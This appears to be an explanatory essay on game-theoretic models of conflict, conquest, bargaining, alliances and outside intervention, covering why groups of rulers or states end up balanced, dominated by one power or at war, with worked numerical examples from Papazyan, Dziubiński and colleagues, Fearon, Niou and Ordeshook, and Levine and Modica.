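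If all lineages start close together, the first force can raise them all to the same maximum level of power. If one starts far ahead, the others give up and it becomes a dictator. An oligarchy forms when several leaders keep pace with one another while everyone else drops out. The model builds on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson on two contenders, the state and society, in which an economy of scale makes it easier for those who already have power to gain more. Papazyan shows that a dictatorship can arise without this economy of scale, which many had thought important for the rise of dictators.

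Among N equal lineages, each has a chance of 1/N, and the marginal gain from more power is λ(N − 1)/N². Equality at full power lasts only while this gain exceeds the marginal cost of upkeep. One of Papazyan's simulations uses λ = 4 and costs that imply a marginal cost of 0.3 at full power. The gain is 1 for two lineages, 0.64 for five and 0.36 for ten. With twelve lineages it is 0.31, slightly above the cost, and with thirteen it falls below the cost, to 0.28.

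A small lead then matters. Suppose that one of the thirteen has maximum power and the other twelve are 2 per cent below it. The leader's gain from upkeep is just over 0.3, so it maintains its power. The others would gain only about 0.28, so they let their power decay, and the gap widens. If there were only two lineages, upkeep would still be worthwhile for both despite such a lead.

Additional powerless lineages do not threaten an oligarchy in the same way. If the maximum level of power is very high, they have almost no chance of winning, so only the number of oligarchs matters. With these costs, up to twelve oligarchs can keep one another in check, however many powerless lineages there are. A dictator becomes stronger as the number of powerless rivals grows, because each rival still has a slight chance of winning. With the same figures, the dictator settles at 61 per cent of the maximum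 power against one rival, 78 per cent against two and 95 per cent against four, with about a 92 per cent chance of winning in each case.

Papazyan concludes that sufficiently large societies become dictatorships or narrow oligarchies unless someone intervenes. The paper's conditions also allow an outcome in which nobody has any power. This equality is stable if the gain from a first unit of power is no greater than its cost, and the gain shrinks as the number of lineages grows. In the example with thirteen lineages, the gain is 0.28 and the cost is 0.75, so no lineage would start acquiring power. The argument that large groups cannot remain equal therefore applies only to equality among lineages that have power. Equality without power is still fragile, because a lineage that somehow acquired about 28 per cent of the maximum while the others had nothing would go on to dominate them.

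Both Papazyan's model and Hirshleifer's can end with one dominant actor. Hirshleifer's contestants can lose the land that supports their armies, but Papazyan's lineages fight over something the winner consumes, and a loser keeps all its power. It falls behind only if it decides that maintaining that power is not worthwhile. Papazyan's model also has no survival minimum, so lineages without power live on and may occasionally win.

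This difference reverses the effect of decisiveness. In Hirshleifer's model, a higher m always weakens a balance. In Papazyan's, doubling λ from 4 to 8 raises the largest group that can remain equal at full power from 12 lineages to 25, because falling behind does more harm and so every lineage has more reason to keep up. But if lineages are already unequal, a higher λ concentrates power faster. Papazyan notes that unequal outcomes would become more likely if winning a contest also added to the winner's power, a change that would bring the model closer to Hirshleifer's.

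The result also depends on how far ahead the lineages look. In the basic model, each generation cares only about its own period. If the lineages are patient enough, Papazyan finds that equality at full power becomes the only stable outcome for a group of any size, because the benefits of reaching the maximum continue indefinitely while the effort to reach it is temporary. The model also keeps the prize fixed as the group grows. If the prize instead grew in proportion to the number of lineages, the gain from a little more power would no longer shrink, and equality in the example above could last in a group of any size.

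Applying the threshold to a real society requires deciding who the contenders are. A country of 100 million people might conduct its politics through ten organised groups. With the simulation's figures, equality at full power would be stable if the contenders were the ten groups, but unstable if they were the individual citizens.

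## Conquest by rulers who look ahead

In Hirshleifer's model, an actor that loses a round keeps part of its land. Many wars instead eliminate one side. If such wars were unavoidable, no value of m could preserve a balance. But rulers can choose peace, and those who look ahead may see that a war would leave them worse off. Whether m = 1 still matters therefore depends on which rulers want to fight.

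Suppose one ruler has 3 units of resources and another has 1. Each commits everything to a war that destroys nothing, and the winner takes all 4 units.

| m | Richer ruler's chance of winning | Richer ruler expects | Poorer ruler expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 2.54 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 75% | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90% | 3.60 | 0.40 |

On average, the richer ruler gains from war at m = 2, and the poorer one gains at m = 0.5. The same figures apply to one round of Hirshleifer's contest between actors with equal fighting shares, who would divide the 4 units into 3.6 and 0.4 at m = 2. In a war of conquest, however, 3.6 is the richer ruler's average outcome, because that ruler ends up with all 4 units nine times in ten and otherwise with nothing.

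This is the distinction between rich-rewarding and poor-rewarding technology, and Dziubiński and colleagues define it for more than the ratio form. Let f(x) be the fighting power that a ruler gets from resources x, so that the chance of beating a ruler with resources y is

p(x, y) = f(x)/(f(x) + f(y))

War is rich-rewarding if f(x)/x rises with x, meaning larger rulers get more fighting power from each unit of resources, and poor-rewarding if f(x)/x falls. In the ratio form, f(x) is x^m, so the boundary is at m = 1. With economies of scale in fighting, the boundary is at sm = 1, as it was under gradual division.

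In the difference form, f(x) is exp(kx), so f(x)/x falls until x reaches 1/k and rises afterwards. With k = 0.04, war favours the poorer of two rulers if both have fewer than 25 units, and the richer if both have more. The same threshold applied in the gradual contest, where an equal division became unstable when each side had 25 units of fighting effort. Under conquest, the threshold determines whether the richer or the poorer ruler wants war, and either kind of war can leave a single ruler.

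### The order of moves

In the conquest model, each kingdom has links to the kingdoms its ruler can reach, usually across a common border, though ships or aircraft can also create links. In each round, a ruler is picked at random and either stays at peace or attacks one or more others in sequence. The attacker adds each loser's resources to its own before the next war. It also takes over the loser's borders, so it may reach kingdoms that were out of range before. If the ruler stays at peace, another is picked at random. The game ends when all remaining rulers have declined to attack in the same round, or when only one is left.

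The rulers care only about the resources they expect to hold at the end, so the length of the wars doesn't matter to them. They don't produce anything, choose how much to arm, or bargain. They know what everyone has and can work out what the others will do at every later stage.

Dziubiński and colleagues look for equilibria in which each ruler's plan depends only on the present situation and is a best reply to the others' plans at every stage. They prove that such an equilibrium always exists. There may be several, but any given ruler has the same expected resources in all of them.

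### Why even the weakest ruler attacks

This example adds a third ruler with 5 units to the two with 3 and 1, to show how war that rewards the richer side leads to a dominant power. All three border one another, and m = 2. The table compares attacking both rivals right away, in the best order, with waiting until they have fought each other and then fighting the winner.

| Ruler's resources | Expects from attacking now | Expects from waiting |
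|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.92 | 5.49 |
| 3 | 3.16 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

Waiting is worse for all three because a merged rival is stronger than its parts. Separately, the rulers with 3 and 1 have fighting powers of 9 and 1. Once one of them has conquered the other, the winner has 4 units and a fighting power of 16. Dziubiński and colleagues prove that the same holds for any rich-rewarding technology:

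p(x, y) × p(x + y, z) > p(x, y + z)

The left-hand side is the chance of beating two rivals one after the other, and the right-hand side is the chance of beating them after they have merged.

The ruler with 5 units should attack the weakest rival first. It beats the ruler with 1 unit 96 per cent of the time, and then has 6 units against 3, which gives it an 80 per cent chance in the second war. Its expected resources rise from 5 to 5.77 with the first war and to 6.92 with both, so it has no reason to stop after the first. Attacking the stronger rival first would give it only 6.52.

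In the model, a ruler is strong if it can attack all the others in some order and be richer than each opponent when they fight. The richest ruler is always strong. Each war in that order raises a strong ruler's expected resources, and waiting can only give its rivals time to merge, so it does best to keep fighting until it has conquered them all or lost, whatever the others plan to do.

The ruler with 3 units is weak, because even after conquering the smallest kingdom it would have 4 units against 5. The ruler with 1 unit is weaker still. It would prefer to keep what it has, but it knows that the ruler with 5 units will attack as soon as it can. If it immediately attacks the ruler with 3 units and then fights the one with 5, it has about a 4 per cent chance of winning both wars and can expect 0.35 units. If it lets the richest ruler move first, it can expect 0.28. It therefore attacks, even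 though it expects to lose about two thirds of its resources.

The main theorem extends this reasoning to any resources, exact ties aside, and any connected network (one in which a chain of links joins every kingdom to every other). If war is rich-rewarding, each ruler attacks a neighbour when its turn comes as long as at least three rulers remain. When two remain, the richer one attacks. Fighting therefore continues until one ruler is left. In the example, the ruler with 5 units is the last one left about 66 per cent of the time, the ruler with 3 units 30 per cent, and the ruler with 1 unit 4 per cent.

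A few links between kingdoms are enough for one ruler to end up with all of them. This happens in a long chain, where each kingdom has at most two neighbours, just as it does when every kingdom borders every other. But two islands that cannot reach each other end up with one ruler each, until ships connect them.

The links do affect who wins. A ruler of middling wealth can be strong if it has poor neighbours to conquer first, while a richer one surrounded by still richer kingdoms is weak. As m grows, a weak ruler's chance of final victory falls to zero. Gaining access to a poor kingdom can even be worth a risky war. In an example from Dziubiński and colleagues, four kingdoms in a row have 1.9, 2, 2.01 and 1 units of wealth, and m = 2. The ruler with 2 units does best to attack its slightly richer neighbour first, because winning gives it access to the poorest kingdom at the end of the row.

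Conquest also becomes easier with each victory. Among equal kingdoms with m = 2, a ruler has a 50 per cent chance of winning the first war, 80 per cent of winning the second after winning the first, and 90 per cent of winning the third after winning both. In the version of their paper published in 2021, Dziubiński and colleagues connect this pattern of slow and then rapid growth with the rise of the first Chinese empire.

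Dziubiński and colleagues also examine a version with only one attack per turn, to check whether the result depends on letting a ruler attack everyone in a single turn while the others look on. They prove that a single ruler still emerges if only one ruler is strong at the start. They have no proof for cases with several strong rulers, but they computed equilibria for 1,000 random ten-kingdom examples at each of 200 combinations of m, number of links and spread of resources. In every example, all the rulers attacked whenever they could. The richest ruler does better in this version than in the original.

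The theorem depends more on its other assumptions. Wars must destroy little, rulers must not mind risk, and victims must fight alone, since heavy losses can keep the peace and defensive alliances can stop a conqueror. War must also be rich-rewarding, and Dziubiński and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether it is. They cite the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who concluded from the Napoleonic Wars that an army twice the size of its opponent almost never lost. A ruler with twice its rival's resources wins 80 per cent of the time at m = 2 and 94 per cent at m = 4, so Clausewitz's remark would imply a value of m well above 1. But his remark is about battles, and a ruler who loses a battle does not always lose the whole kingdom.

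When m is above 1, foresight strengthens Hirshleifer's conclusion. His actors have to fight in every round and don't see where the fighting leads. The rulers in the conquest model see where it leads and can stop, but the richest doesn't want to, and the rest attack because they expect to be attacked.

### Peace that rests on the fear of more war

In Hirshleifer's model, the balance between actors corrects itself when m is below 1. When rulers look ahead, however, the poorer of two rulers gains from war, so it attacks, and one of them disappears. If they hold 3 units and 1 unit and m = 0.5, the poorer ruler has a 37 per cent chance of taking everything. Two unequal rulers therefore cannot remain at peace whether m is above or below 1. In Hirshleifer's model, by contrast, anarchy is easiest to sustain with two actors.

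With three rulers, peace becomes possible. Suppose one has 1.5 units and the others have 1 each, all three border one another, and m = 0.5. A ruler with 1 unit that attacks the richest has a 45 per cent chance of winning. If no other war followed, it could expect 1.12 units, slightly more than it has now. But victory would leave it with 2.5 units and a neighbour with 1, and that neighbour would then gain from attacking it. Its chance of winning both wars is about 28 per cent, so it can expect only 0.96 units from starting the first. It therefore stays at peace, and so do the others, whose prospects from starting a war are no better.

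This peace holds only because a first war would certainly lead to a second. If the two remaining rulers could promise to leave each other alone, the first attack would be worthwhile. Hirshleifer's balance at the same value of m doesn't depend on the threat of a second war, because a defeated actor survives and regains its land.

One ruler can become too rich for the peace to last. If the other two have 1 unit each and m = 0.5, peace fails once the richest has more than about 1.71 units. If the richest has 4 units, a ruler with 1 unit who attacks it can expect to end up with 1.38 on average, even though a second war will follow. If the richest has 100 units, a poor ruler has only an 8 per cent chance of winning both wars, but that chance is worth 8.4 units on average. As the rich kingdom's resources, R, grow, the odds of defeating it fall roughly in proportion to 1/R^m, while the prize grows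 in proportion to R. When m is below 1, the prize therefore grows faster than the odds fall. Dziubiński and colleagues prove that in any connected network, if one ruler is rich enough, wars continue until only one ruler is left.

The rich ruler does not want this war. With 1.8 units, it can expect to end up with only about 1.36, whereas with 1.7 it would have kept all 1.7. It might benefit from giving away some of its resources, but the model does not allow gifts.

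The poor rulers may also be reluctant to attack. When the richest has 4 units, a poor ruler that attacks can expect 1.38, but one that lets the other poor ruler attack and then fights the winner can expect 1.85. Waiting is better because, under a poor-rewarding technology, rivals are weaker merged than separate. Each poor ruler therefore waits while the other still has a turn to come, and the last to move attacks.

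A war can also lead to peace. In one example, a central kingdom has 1.5 units, and four outer kingdoms that border only the centre have 1 unit each. At m = 0.5, an outer ruler can expect 1.12 units from attacking the centre. Whoever wins then has 2.5 units and three neighbours. If one of those neighbours attacked, it would set off a war to the finish and could expect only 0.94 units, less than the 1 unit it already has, so the fighting stops with four rulers left. The risk of a war to the finish did not deter the first attack because the outer rulers knew that the fighting would stop after it.

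These examples suggest that peace needs fairly equal resources. Dziubiński and colleagues also computed equilibria for random networks of ten kingdoms, and at both m = 0.05 and m = 0.8, peace was more common when they drew the kingdoms' resources from a narrower range. They proved that peace can hold, but they have no general rule for when it does. An m below 1 therefore protects much less against conquest than against gradual loss.

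### Land in exchange for peace

Rulers who foresee a ruinous war might prefer to hand over some land. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that can do this. In each period, state A proposes a division of the territory, and state B accepts it or goes to war. War harms both states and eliminates one of them. The chance of winning depends on the land each state held before the latest proposal, since a state needs time to turn new land into military strength.

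B faces a dilemma of appeasement. If it gives up land now, it will be weaker in the next period, and A may then ask for more. Neither state can commit to making no further demands. Fearon proves that the states still avoid war if three conditions hold: they do not like risk for its own sake, they can divide the territory as finely as they wish, and a small change in land never causes a jump in the chance of winning. A can then always find a demand small enough for B to accept.

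In Fearon's simplest version, a state's chance of winning rises linearly with its share of the land. Suppose the whole territory is worth 1 per period, war costs B 0.5, and each period counts 90 per cent as much as the one before. In the decisive case below, each extra percentage point of land adds two points to a state's chance of winning, until a state with three quarters of the land is certain to win. In the indecisive case, it adds only half a point. Near an even division, these slopes match the ratio form with m = 2 and m = 0.5.

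| Period | A's share, decisive case | A's share, indecisive case |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | 53% | 72% |
| 20 | 59% | 64% |
| 30 | 68% | 62% |
| 36 | 100% | 61% |

In the decisive case, B gives up its territory slice by slice, without a war, and loses the last of it in the thirty-sixth period. B would lose more by fighting for each slice than by giving it up, even counting its weaker future position. Fearon calls this "salami tactics", a phrase he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. The right to make proposals does not always help A. If A started with 40 per cent, it would have to appease B, and its share would shrink to 5 per cent, at which point B would lose more than it gained by conquering the rest.

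In the indecisive case, A begins with 90 per cent of the land and gives up most of its lead. B starts with 10 per cent but would win a war 30 per cent of the time, so it will not accept so small a share for long. As B gains land, its chance of winning rises only half as fast as its share, and it is no longer dissatisfied once it has 40 per cent. A keeps the larger share because only A makes proposals. That advantage becomes negligible when the states are very patient or war causes very small losses.

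At a slope of exactly 1, neither force operates. A would take half a percentage point of the territory in every period until B had nothing, but if B made the proposals, B would take land from A instead. Here too, m = 1 is a neutral point, and the result depends on something other than the technology of war, in this case who makes the proposals.

Fearon shows that the contrast does not depend on who makes the proposals, provided that either state can always choose war and that land moves in only one direction. He considers cases in which each state would rather fight than permanently accept some divisions of the land. If fighting is indecisive and the initial division is not extreme, any peaceful path then leads towards rough equality. If fighting is decisive and the initial division is clearly unequal, the smaller state loses all or nearly all of its land. A roughly equal division may last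 even when fighting is decisive, depending on the rules of bargaining.

Bargaining therefore restores the two-actor balance that conquest had destroyed at low m. The poorer state can now improve its position by threatening war, without risking its existence by fighting one. At high m, bargaining avoids the losses from fighting, but the smaller state still does not survive.

Fearon thought his logic was quite different from Hirshleifer's. In his reading, Hirshleifer's anarchy breaks down because decisive fighting leads both sides to spend everything on arms, which leaves nothing to divide. That does happen as m approaches 1. But the holdings in Hirshleifer's model also diverge above m = 1 when both fighting shares are fixed, which is close to what happens between Fearon's states. Fearon adds that he got very similar results when war only redivided the land instead of eliminating the loser.

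The peaceful result fails when a small concession has a large military effect. Suppose two states share a territory with a river down the middle, and a state with land on both banks would be certain to win any war. Each now holds its own side, but A has better arms and would win a war 60 per cent of the time. Both would prefer a 60 to 40 division to a destructive war. B cannot agree to it, because A would then hold land on both banks and could demand everything. If both states are patient and war is not too destructive, they fight. Fearon mentions the Golan Heights as territory that might have this effect.

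War can break out for a similar reason if the states can trade land only in fixed pieces. The larger state makes the demands that lead to war when fighting is decisive, and the smaller state makes them when fighting is indecisive. The aggressor switches between rich and poor in the same way in the conquest model.

### When strength changes by chance

In Fearon's model, a state becomes stronger only by gaining land that its rival agrees to give up. Real states also grow stronger through inventions, good harvests or able generals. Krainin and Wiseman (2016), in *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems*, modeled any number of countries that bargain while their military strength varies partly at random. If the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and soon spreads to all of them.

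Patience usually helps rivals cooperate, because it gives them more to lose from a breakdown. *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2016) explains why it can have the opposite effect, using the example of firms that can drive one another into bankruptcy. Wiseman cites the price war of 1824–1826 between steamboat lines from New Jersey to Manhattan, in which Cornelius Vanderbilt's Union Line at one point charged nothing and gave passengers a free dinner, and its poorer competitor collapsed.

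The same argument works for two countries. Suppose the whole territory is worth 100 over the long run, and at any time one country is four times as strong as the other, though chance will eventually reverse their positions. At m = 0.5, the stronger side wins a final war two thirds of the time. Very patient countries care little about the temporary losses from that war, so the stronger one can expect about 67 by fighting now. The weaker one would promise it 67 in return for peace. But once their positions are reversed, the country that made the promise can expect 67 by fighting and will no longer keep its word. The two claims add up to more than 100, so no division of the territory can satisfy both. The country that is stronger today foresees that the promise will be broken, so it attacks while it still has the advantage.

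This argument does not require m to be above 1. A higher m makes a given advantage more tempting, but patient rivals will fight even at a low m if the advantage is large enough. A low m protects Fearon's states because land and power move together and a settlement can adjust as they change, but it does not protect rivals when power can shift suddenly after the settlement.

Lasting damage can still prevent the war. Wiseman's result holds only if the winner's expected gain exceeds an equal share of what the rivals could earn together. If the final war permanently destroyed 30 per cent of the territory's value, a two-thirds chance of winning the rest would be worth about 47 per cent of the original value, less than the 50 per cent from sharing equally.

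Krainin and Wiseman find that when patience is limited, peace is easier to sustain if countries are equally strong or if something preserves existing inequalities. In the example above, a country that expected to remain four times as strong could settle for two thirds of the territory without fearing that its rival would later demand more. They also find that the number of countries has no consistent effect. For instance, three countries might be able to keep the peace where two or four could not. Wiseman reports something similar for firms.

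All these results assume that actors start wars when they expect to gain. *A Long Run Evolutionary Analysis of Group Conflict* instead takes the tendency to start conflicts as given. Domination by one group is then more persistent if stronger groups are more likely to attack, and a balance of power is more persistent if weaker ones are. The contest success function can affect how long it takes to reach the long-run result, but not the result itself. In the conquest model, m matters because it determines which rulers profit from attacking. If rulers attack out of habit or ideology, a low m might slow the rise of a dominant power without preventing it.

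## Alliances, outside intervention and rule by consent

The conquest theorem assumes that victims fight alone. Dziubiński and colleagues' formula for the chance of winning also shows how large a defensive alliance has to be to stop a conqueror.

Suppose that three rulers have 4, 3 and 2 units of resources, and m = 2. The richest would win a war against the ruler with 3 units 64 per cent of the time. If the two poorer rulers always fight as one army, they have 5 units, and the richest would win only 39 per cent of the time. Attacking them would leave the richest with about 3.5 units on average, less than the current 4, so the richest stays at peace. But an alliance of rulers with 3 units and 1 unit would not deter a ruler with 5, who would end up with about 5.5 on average by attacking. Whenever m is above 1 and war destroys nothing, attacking a united opposition increases the attacker's expected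 resources only if the attacker has more than half of the total.

The allies also have to join the fight. A ruler that stays out avoids the war, and may hope that the attacker will stop after its first victim.

### The interest in blocking a winner

Self-interest may be enough to make them fight. *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) assumes that national leaders want more resources but that concern for their countries' survival restrains them. In the theory, only a coalition with more than half of all resources can destroy the states outside it. Luck plays no part, so m is effectively infinite.

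Suppose three states have 45, 35 and 20 units of resources. Any two hold more than half the total, so any two can destroy the third. Suppose the two smaller states plan to destroy the largest and divide its resources. If either came out with more than 50 units, it could then destroy its partner, so each will insist on exactly 50. The largest state can break up the plot by giving 15 units to the state with 35. That state then has 50, as much as it would have had after the war, so it has no reason to fight.

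The three states now hold 30, 50 and 20 units. The state with 50 cannot defeat the other two together, because they also hold 50. Neither will help it grow, because the helper would be its next victim. It would gain nothing by helping either of them against the other. All three survive without an enforcer, even though any coalition with more than half the units would be certain to win a war.

In this theory, a small state can be safe, but only if others need it to form a winning coalition. If three states hold 49, 49 and 2 units, the smallest can give either of the others a majority, so each large state has a reason to stop the other from absorbing it. If four states hold 40, 40, 15 and 5 units, adding the smallest to a losing coalition never makes it a winning one. Niou and Ordeshook call such a state inessential, and the others can divide its holdings among themselves without upsetting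 the balance.

Ordeshook, Niou and Rose distinguish two kinds of stability. A system is stable if no state risks losing its sovereignty. Resources are stable if their distribution changes only because some economies do better than others. The three states in the example kept their sovereignty, but the largest had to give up a third of its resources to keep its own. Growth can also undo the settlement. If the state with 50 units grows by 4 per cent while the others do not grow, it has 52 units against their combined 50 and can destroy both. They would have to act before it grew, so the theory also has to deal with preventive war.

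In 1986 Niou and Ordeshook used cooperative game theory, which concentrates on what coalitions can achieve. In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990), they instead modelled each state's separate moves, with nothing outside the game to enforce agreements. They asked when sovereignty could survive through a balance of power or through collective security, in which all states are supposed to resist any aggressor. They concluded only that anarchy yields stability in at least one abstract world. A working-paper version, *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, compares this world with the frictionless planes of physics. A proof that such a world exists refutes the claim that decisive fighting must produce a dominant power, but it does not show how closely real states resemble those in the model.

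### Allies who expect betrayal

In the three-state example, fear of a partner's future strength deters all three states from attacking, but it may not if they care more about expected gains than about survival. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) analyses an authoritarian government in which three agents share the spoils of office according to their power. Any one of them, or any two together, can start a conflict, and a contest success function gives each side's odds of winning. In this model, coalitions can form even though the partners foresee that they will turn on each other after winning.

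The ratio form shows how this could be worthwhile. Suppose three rulers have 1 unit of resources each, m = 2, and two of them pool their forces against the third. They win 80 per cent of the time and then fight each other for all 3 units, with an even chance. Each partner therefore has a 40 per cent chance of ending up with everything, so it expects 1.2 units, more than the 1 unit it has in peace. A ruler that only wants to maximise its expected resources would join the coalition, but one that puts survival first would refuse because of the 60 per cent risk of elimination. The partners' expected gain is zero at m = 1 and negative below that, so indecisive fighting protects the third ruler even against a coalition.

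Three rivals may also find no division that all of them prefer to war. When two rivals know each other's strength, the destruction from war normally leaves room for a bargain. Gallop (2016), in *More Dangerous Than Dyads*, showed that this reasoning depends on having exactly two rivals, and that war can be an equilibrium among three even without hidden information or commitment problems.

The same three equal rulers show one way bargaining can fail. Suppose the total is worth 100 and war destroys 10 per cent of it. Any pair can expect 72 from attacking the third, so peace has to give every pair at least 72. But an equal division gives each pair only about 67, and any other division leaves some pair with less. If war destroyed 20 per cent, a pair could expect only 64, and an equal division would satisfy everyone.

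Niou and Zeigler (2019), in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, note that states facing a shared enemy may be long-standing foes themselves, and must weigh the outside threat against the risk of disputes within the alliance. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, argues that in systems of three great powers the two weaker ones usually ally against the strongest, as balance-of-power theory predicts. Yet he also finds such systems more warlike than those with two great powers or with many. Alliances can therefore stop one state from dominating without keeping the peace, and Niou and Ordeshook's theory is mainly about preventing domination.

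### Luck and the rise of a dominant power

Help can also come from powers outside the contest. The economists David Levine and Salvatore Modica built a theory of outside help in which the contestants fight whenever they can reach each other. In the basic model of *Intervention and Peace* (Levine and Modica, 2016), two societies compete for a region with no mountains or seas to protect them. At most one unit of land changes hands in each period, and a society with more land is more likely to win the next unit. The weaker society can still win land by luck, but large upsets are very rare.

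Suppose the region has five units of land and the societies are equally well organised. The weaker society loses a unit in half of all rounds. The stronger society loses a unit in 5 per cent of rounds when it holds three, and in 0.5 per cent when it holds four. When it holds all five, rebels win one back in 0.05 per cent of rounds.

From a split of three to two, ordinary luck is enough for one society to win all the land, which takes about four rounds on average. It then holds everything for about 2,000 rounds before it loses a unit, and 99 times out of 100 it recovers that unit before losing another. Its rival needs several unlikely events in a row to overtake it, which takes about 2.2 million rounds. In the long run, one society or the other controls the whole region 99.9 per cent of the time.

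Levine and Modica write the chance that a stronger society loses land as a multiple of ε^r, where ε is a small number and r, the resistance, rises with the society's advantage. The time needed to replace one dominant society with the other is roughly ε^(−R), where R is the sum of the resistances along the way. In the example, ε is 0.1 and the resistances are 1, 2 and 3, so R is 6. As ε shrinks, one society or the other is dominant almost all of the time. If one society gets more fighting power from each unit of land, it dominates in the long run.

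Hirshleifer's limit on m does not keep this kind of contest stable. Even at m = 0.5, a society with three units of land has a 55 per cent chance of winning the next unit from a society with two. In Hirshleifer's model all the land is at stake in every round, so the larger side has more to lose. If the two sides fight over only one unit at the border, both risk the same amount, and the larger side gains on average at any m above zero. Whether the balance corrects itself therefore depends on how much land each round puts at risk, as well as on how decisive the fighting is.

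Levine and Modica illustrate the role of luck with two acts of defiance. In Alsace-Lorraine in 1913, German soldiers beat a shoemaker who had laughed at them, and up to 3,000 people protested, but Germany kept control. In Wuhan in 1911, a rebel injured himself with his own bomb, and soldiers mutinied to save him from execution. Similar revolts had failed over the previous decade, but this one brought down the Chinese empire in less than a year.

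Levine and Modica (2013), in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, also found that a single state ruled the whole region for about 72 per cent of the time in China from 221 BCE, 87 per cent in Egypt from 2686 to 1069 BCE, and 84 per cent in Persia from 550 BCE to 651 CE. These periods make dominance look more common than it was, because each begins at about the time one state united the region. A single state seldom ruled all of India, or all of continental Europe after Rome. In their chapter of *The Handbook of Historical Economics* (Bisin and Federico, 2021), Levine and Modica put the combined figure for China, India and Europe at about 37 per cent over roughly two millennia before the industrial revolution.

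### Outsiders who back the weaker side

Levine and Modica attribute the exceptions to the strength of outsiders who could intervene at little risk. England's population was about 8 per cent of continental Europe's, and the sea protected it while it backed the weaker side in one continental war after another. Central Asia, whose armies repeatedly invaded India, had about 5 per cent of India's population, and Mongolia had less than half a per cent of China's. The explanation fits these cases, but three regions are too few to rule out other explanations, and England also had continental ambitions.

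If each advance draws in outside help for the loser, gaining land no longer makes the next advance easier. In Korea in 1950, the United Nations force reversed the North's advance, but its success brought China into the war on the North's side.

The result depends on how early the outsiders step in. Suppose two equal societies share 11 units of land, and a society with 8 or more units very rarely loses any to a rival that has no outside help. Once a society's holdings fall to a certain level, outsiders give it a fixed amount of help, which makes it the stronger side unless it has only one unit left.

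| Holdings at which outsiders help | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | Help comes too late, and one society takes everything |
| 2 units | The losing side moves between 2 and 3 units |
| 3 units | The front moves back and forth, leaving each side with 3 to 8 units |
| 4 units | The front moves back and forth, leaving each side with 4 to 7 units |
| 5 units | One unit changes hands in the middle |

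Levine and Modica call a conflict over a single unit of land a "hot peace", which in practice may mean border skirmishes or two armies facing each other across a neutral zone. They call a conflict over a wider range of land a prolonged war, as in Vietnam, where American and Soviet support kept either side from losing. As intervention increases, it first replaces conquest with a hot peace, then makes the fighting much worse, and finally confines it to the border again. They compare the earliest intervention with the Camp David accords of 1978, after which the United States supported both Israel and Egypt.

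Neither society can escape a prolonged war by refusing to fight, because the one that refused would keep losing land until the outsiders intervened and would never win any back.

Backing the weaker side may not save lives even when it produces a hot peace. According to Levine and Modica, the civil war in Sri Lanka killed about 20 people per 100,000 each year for 26 years, or about 520 per 100,000 in total. The violence that followed the British withdrawal from India killed about 250 per 100,000 and was over in a year. Syria's prolonged war killed about 380 per 100,000 each year.

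According to the handbook chapter, modern wars without outside intervention usually end within four or five years, while those with it can last for decades. Part of this difference may arise because long wars give outsiders more opportunity to join, and a war between evenly matched sides is likely to be long even without intervention.

### Who starts the fighting

In Levine and Modica's model, fighting never stops for long, but the weaker side rarely wins. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Marcos-Prieto (2024), in *Conflict initiation function shapes the evolution of persistent outcomes in group conflict*, instead make attacks rare but give even the weakest attacker some chance of gaining land. In each period the model picks two groups at random, and the chance that one attacks the other depends only on what the two hold. A group that has everything never attacks.

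Their conditions for the long run concern how relative strength affects the willingness to attack:

| Chance of starting a conflict | Distributions that last as attacks become very rare |
|---|---|
| Rises with the attacker's relative strength | One group holds everything |
| Falls with the attacker's relative strength | All groups hold the same amount |
| Does not depend on holdings | Any distribution can arise |

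The reason is that once one group has everything, only a group with nothing can start a war. If strength encourages attacks, two equal groups might fight once in 1,000 rounds, while a group with nothing might rebel only once in a million. Dominance would then last about a thousand times as long as equality. If weakness encourages attacks, these figures might be reversed, so that rebellions would soon break up any dominant group, while equal groups would stay at peace for a long time.

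This result is independent of the odds of winning only if even a group with nothing has some chance of gaining land, and the exact ratio form does not meet that condition. Both theories describe what happens as some event becomes extremely rare. The result depends on the odds of winning if victories by the weak are much rarer than attacks, as Levine and Modica assume, and on who starts the attacks if attacks are the rarer event. Real conflicts might fall anywhere between these extremes, and neither theory includes an estimate of where.

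Strong groups may attack more often because they expect to win, or because their leaders want a foreign war to stay in power. Weak groups may attack more often because they have little to lose, or because a natural barrier protects them from retaliation. Decisive weapons could therefore favour dominance both by helping the strong win and by making them more willing to attack. Bilancini and colleagues add that an outside power can change the willingness to attack without sending troops, as Rome and Pontus did among the small kingdoms of Anatolia in the early first century BCE.

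### A peace that costs almost as much as war

Even when nobody attacks, the contestants have to stay armed. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. In the model, arms also give a state more influence over other disputes. The states can cooperate by limiting their arms, but only if neither could gain by suddenly building up and attacking.

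Suppose each state has 100 units of resources per round, making or keeping a gun takes one unit, and conquest requires at least twice as many guns as the victim has. If a state can put all its resources into guns before its rival reacts, each needs more than 50 guns to be safe. The states never fight, but they put over half of their resources into arms every round. If conquest required three times as many guns as the victim has, 34 guns each would be enough.

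Early warning can reduce the cost further. If a state could add only 20 guns before its rival noticed and responded, 21 each would be enough even at a ratio of two to one, because a surprise build-up would reach only 41, short of the 42 it would need. Inspections that let each state see what the other is doing could save more than half of the arms budget without any change in weapons or intentions. The states would still need 21 guns each, which a common authority might make unnecessary.

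### A pact or a protector

Hirshleifer's model shows what actors could gain by agreeing to a common authority. When two actors share 200 hectares and m = 2/3, each has an income of 50 under anarchy. If each gave 20 to a common guard that made their own arms unnecessary, each would keep 80. They would gain much less at m = 0.5, since each already has an income of about 67 under anarchy.

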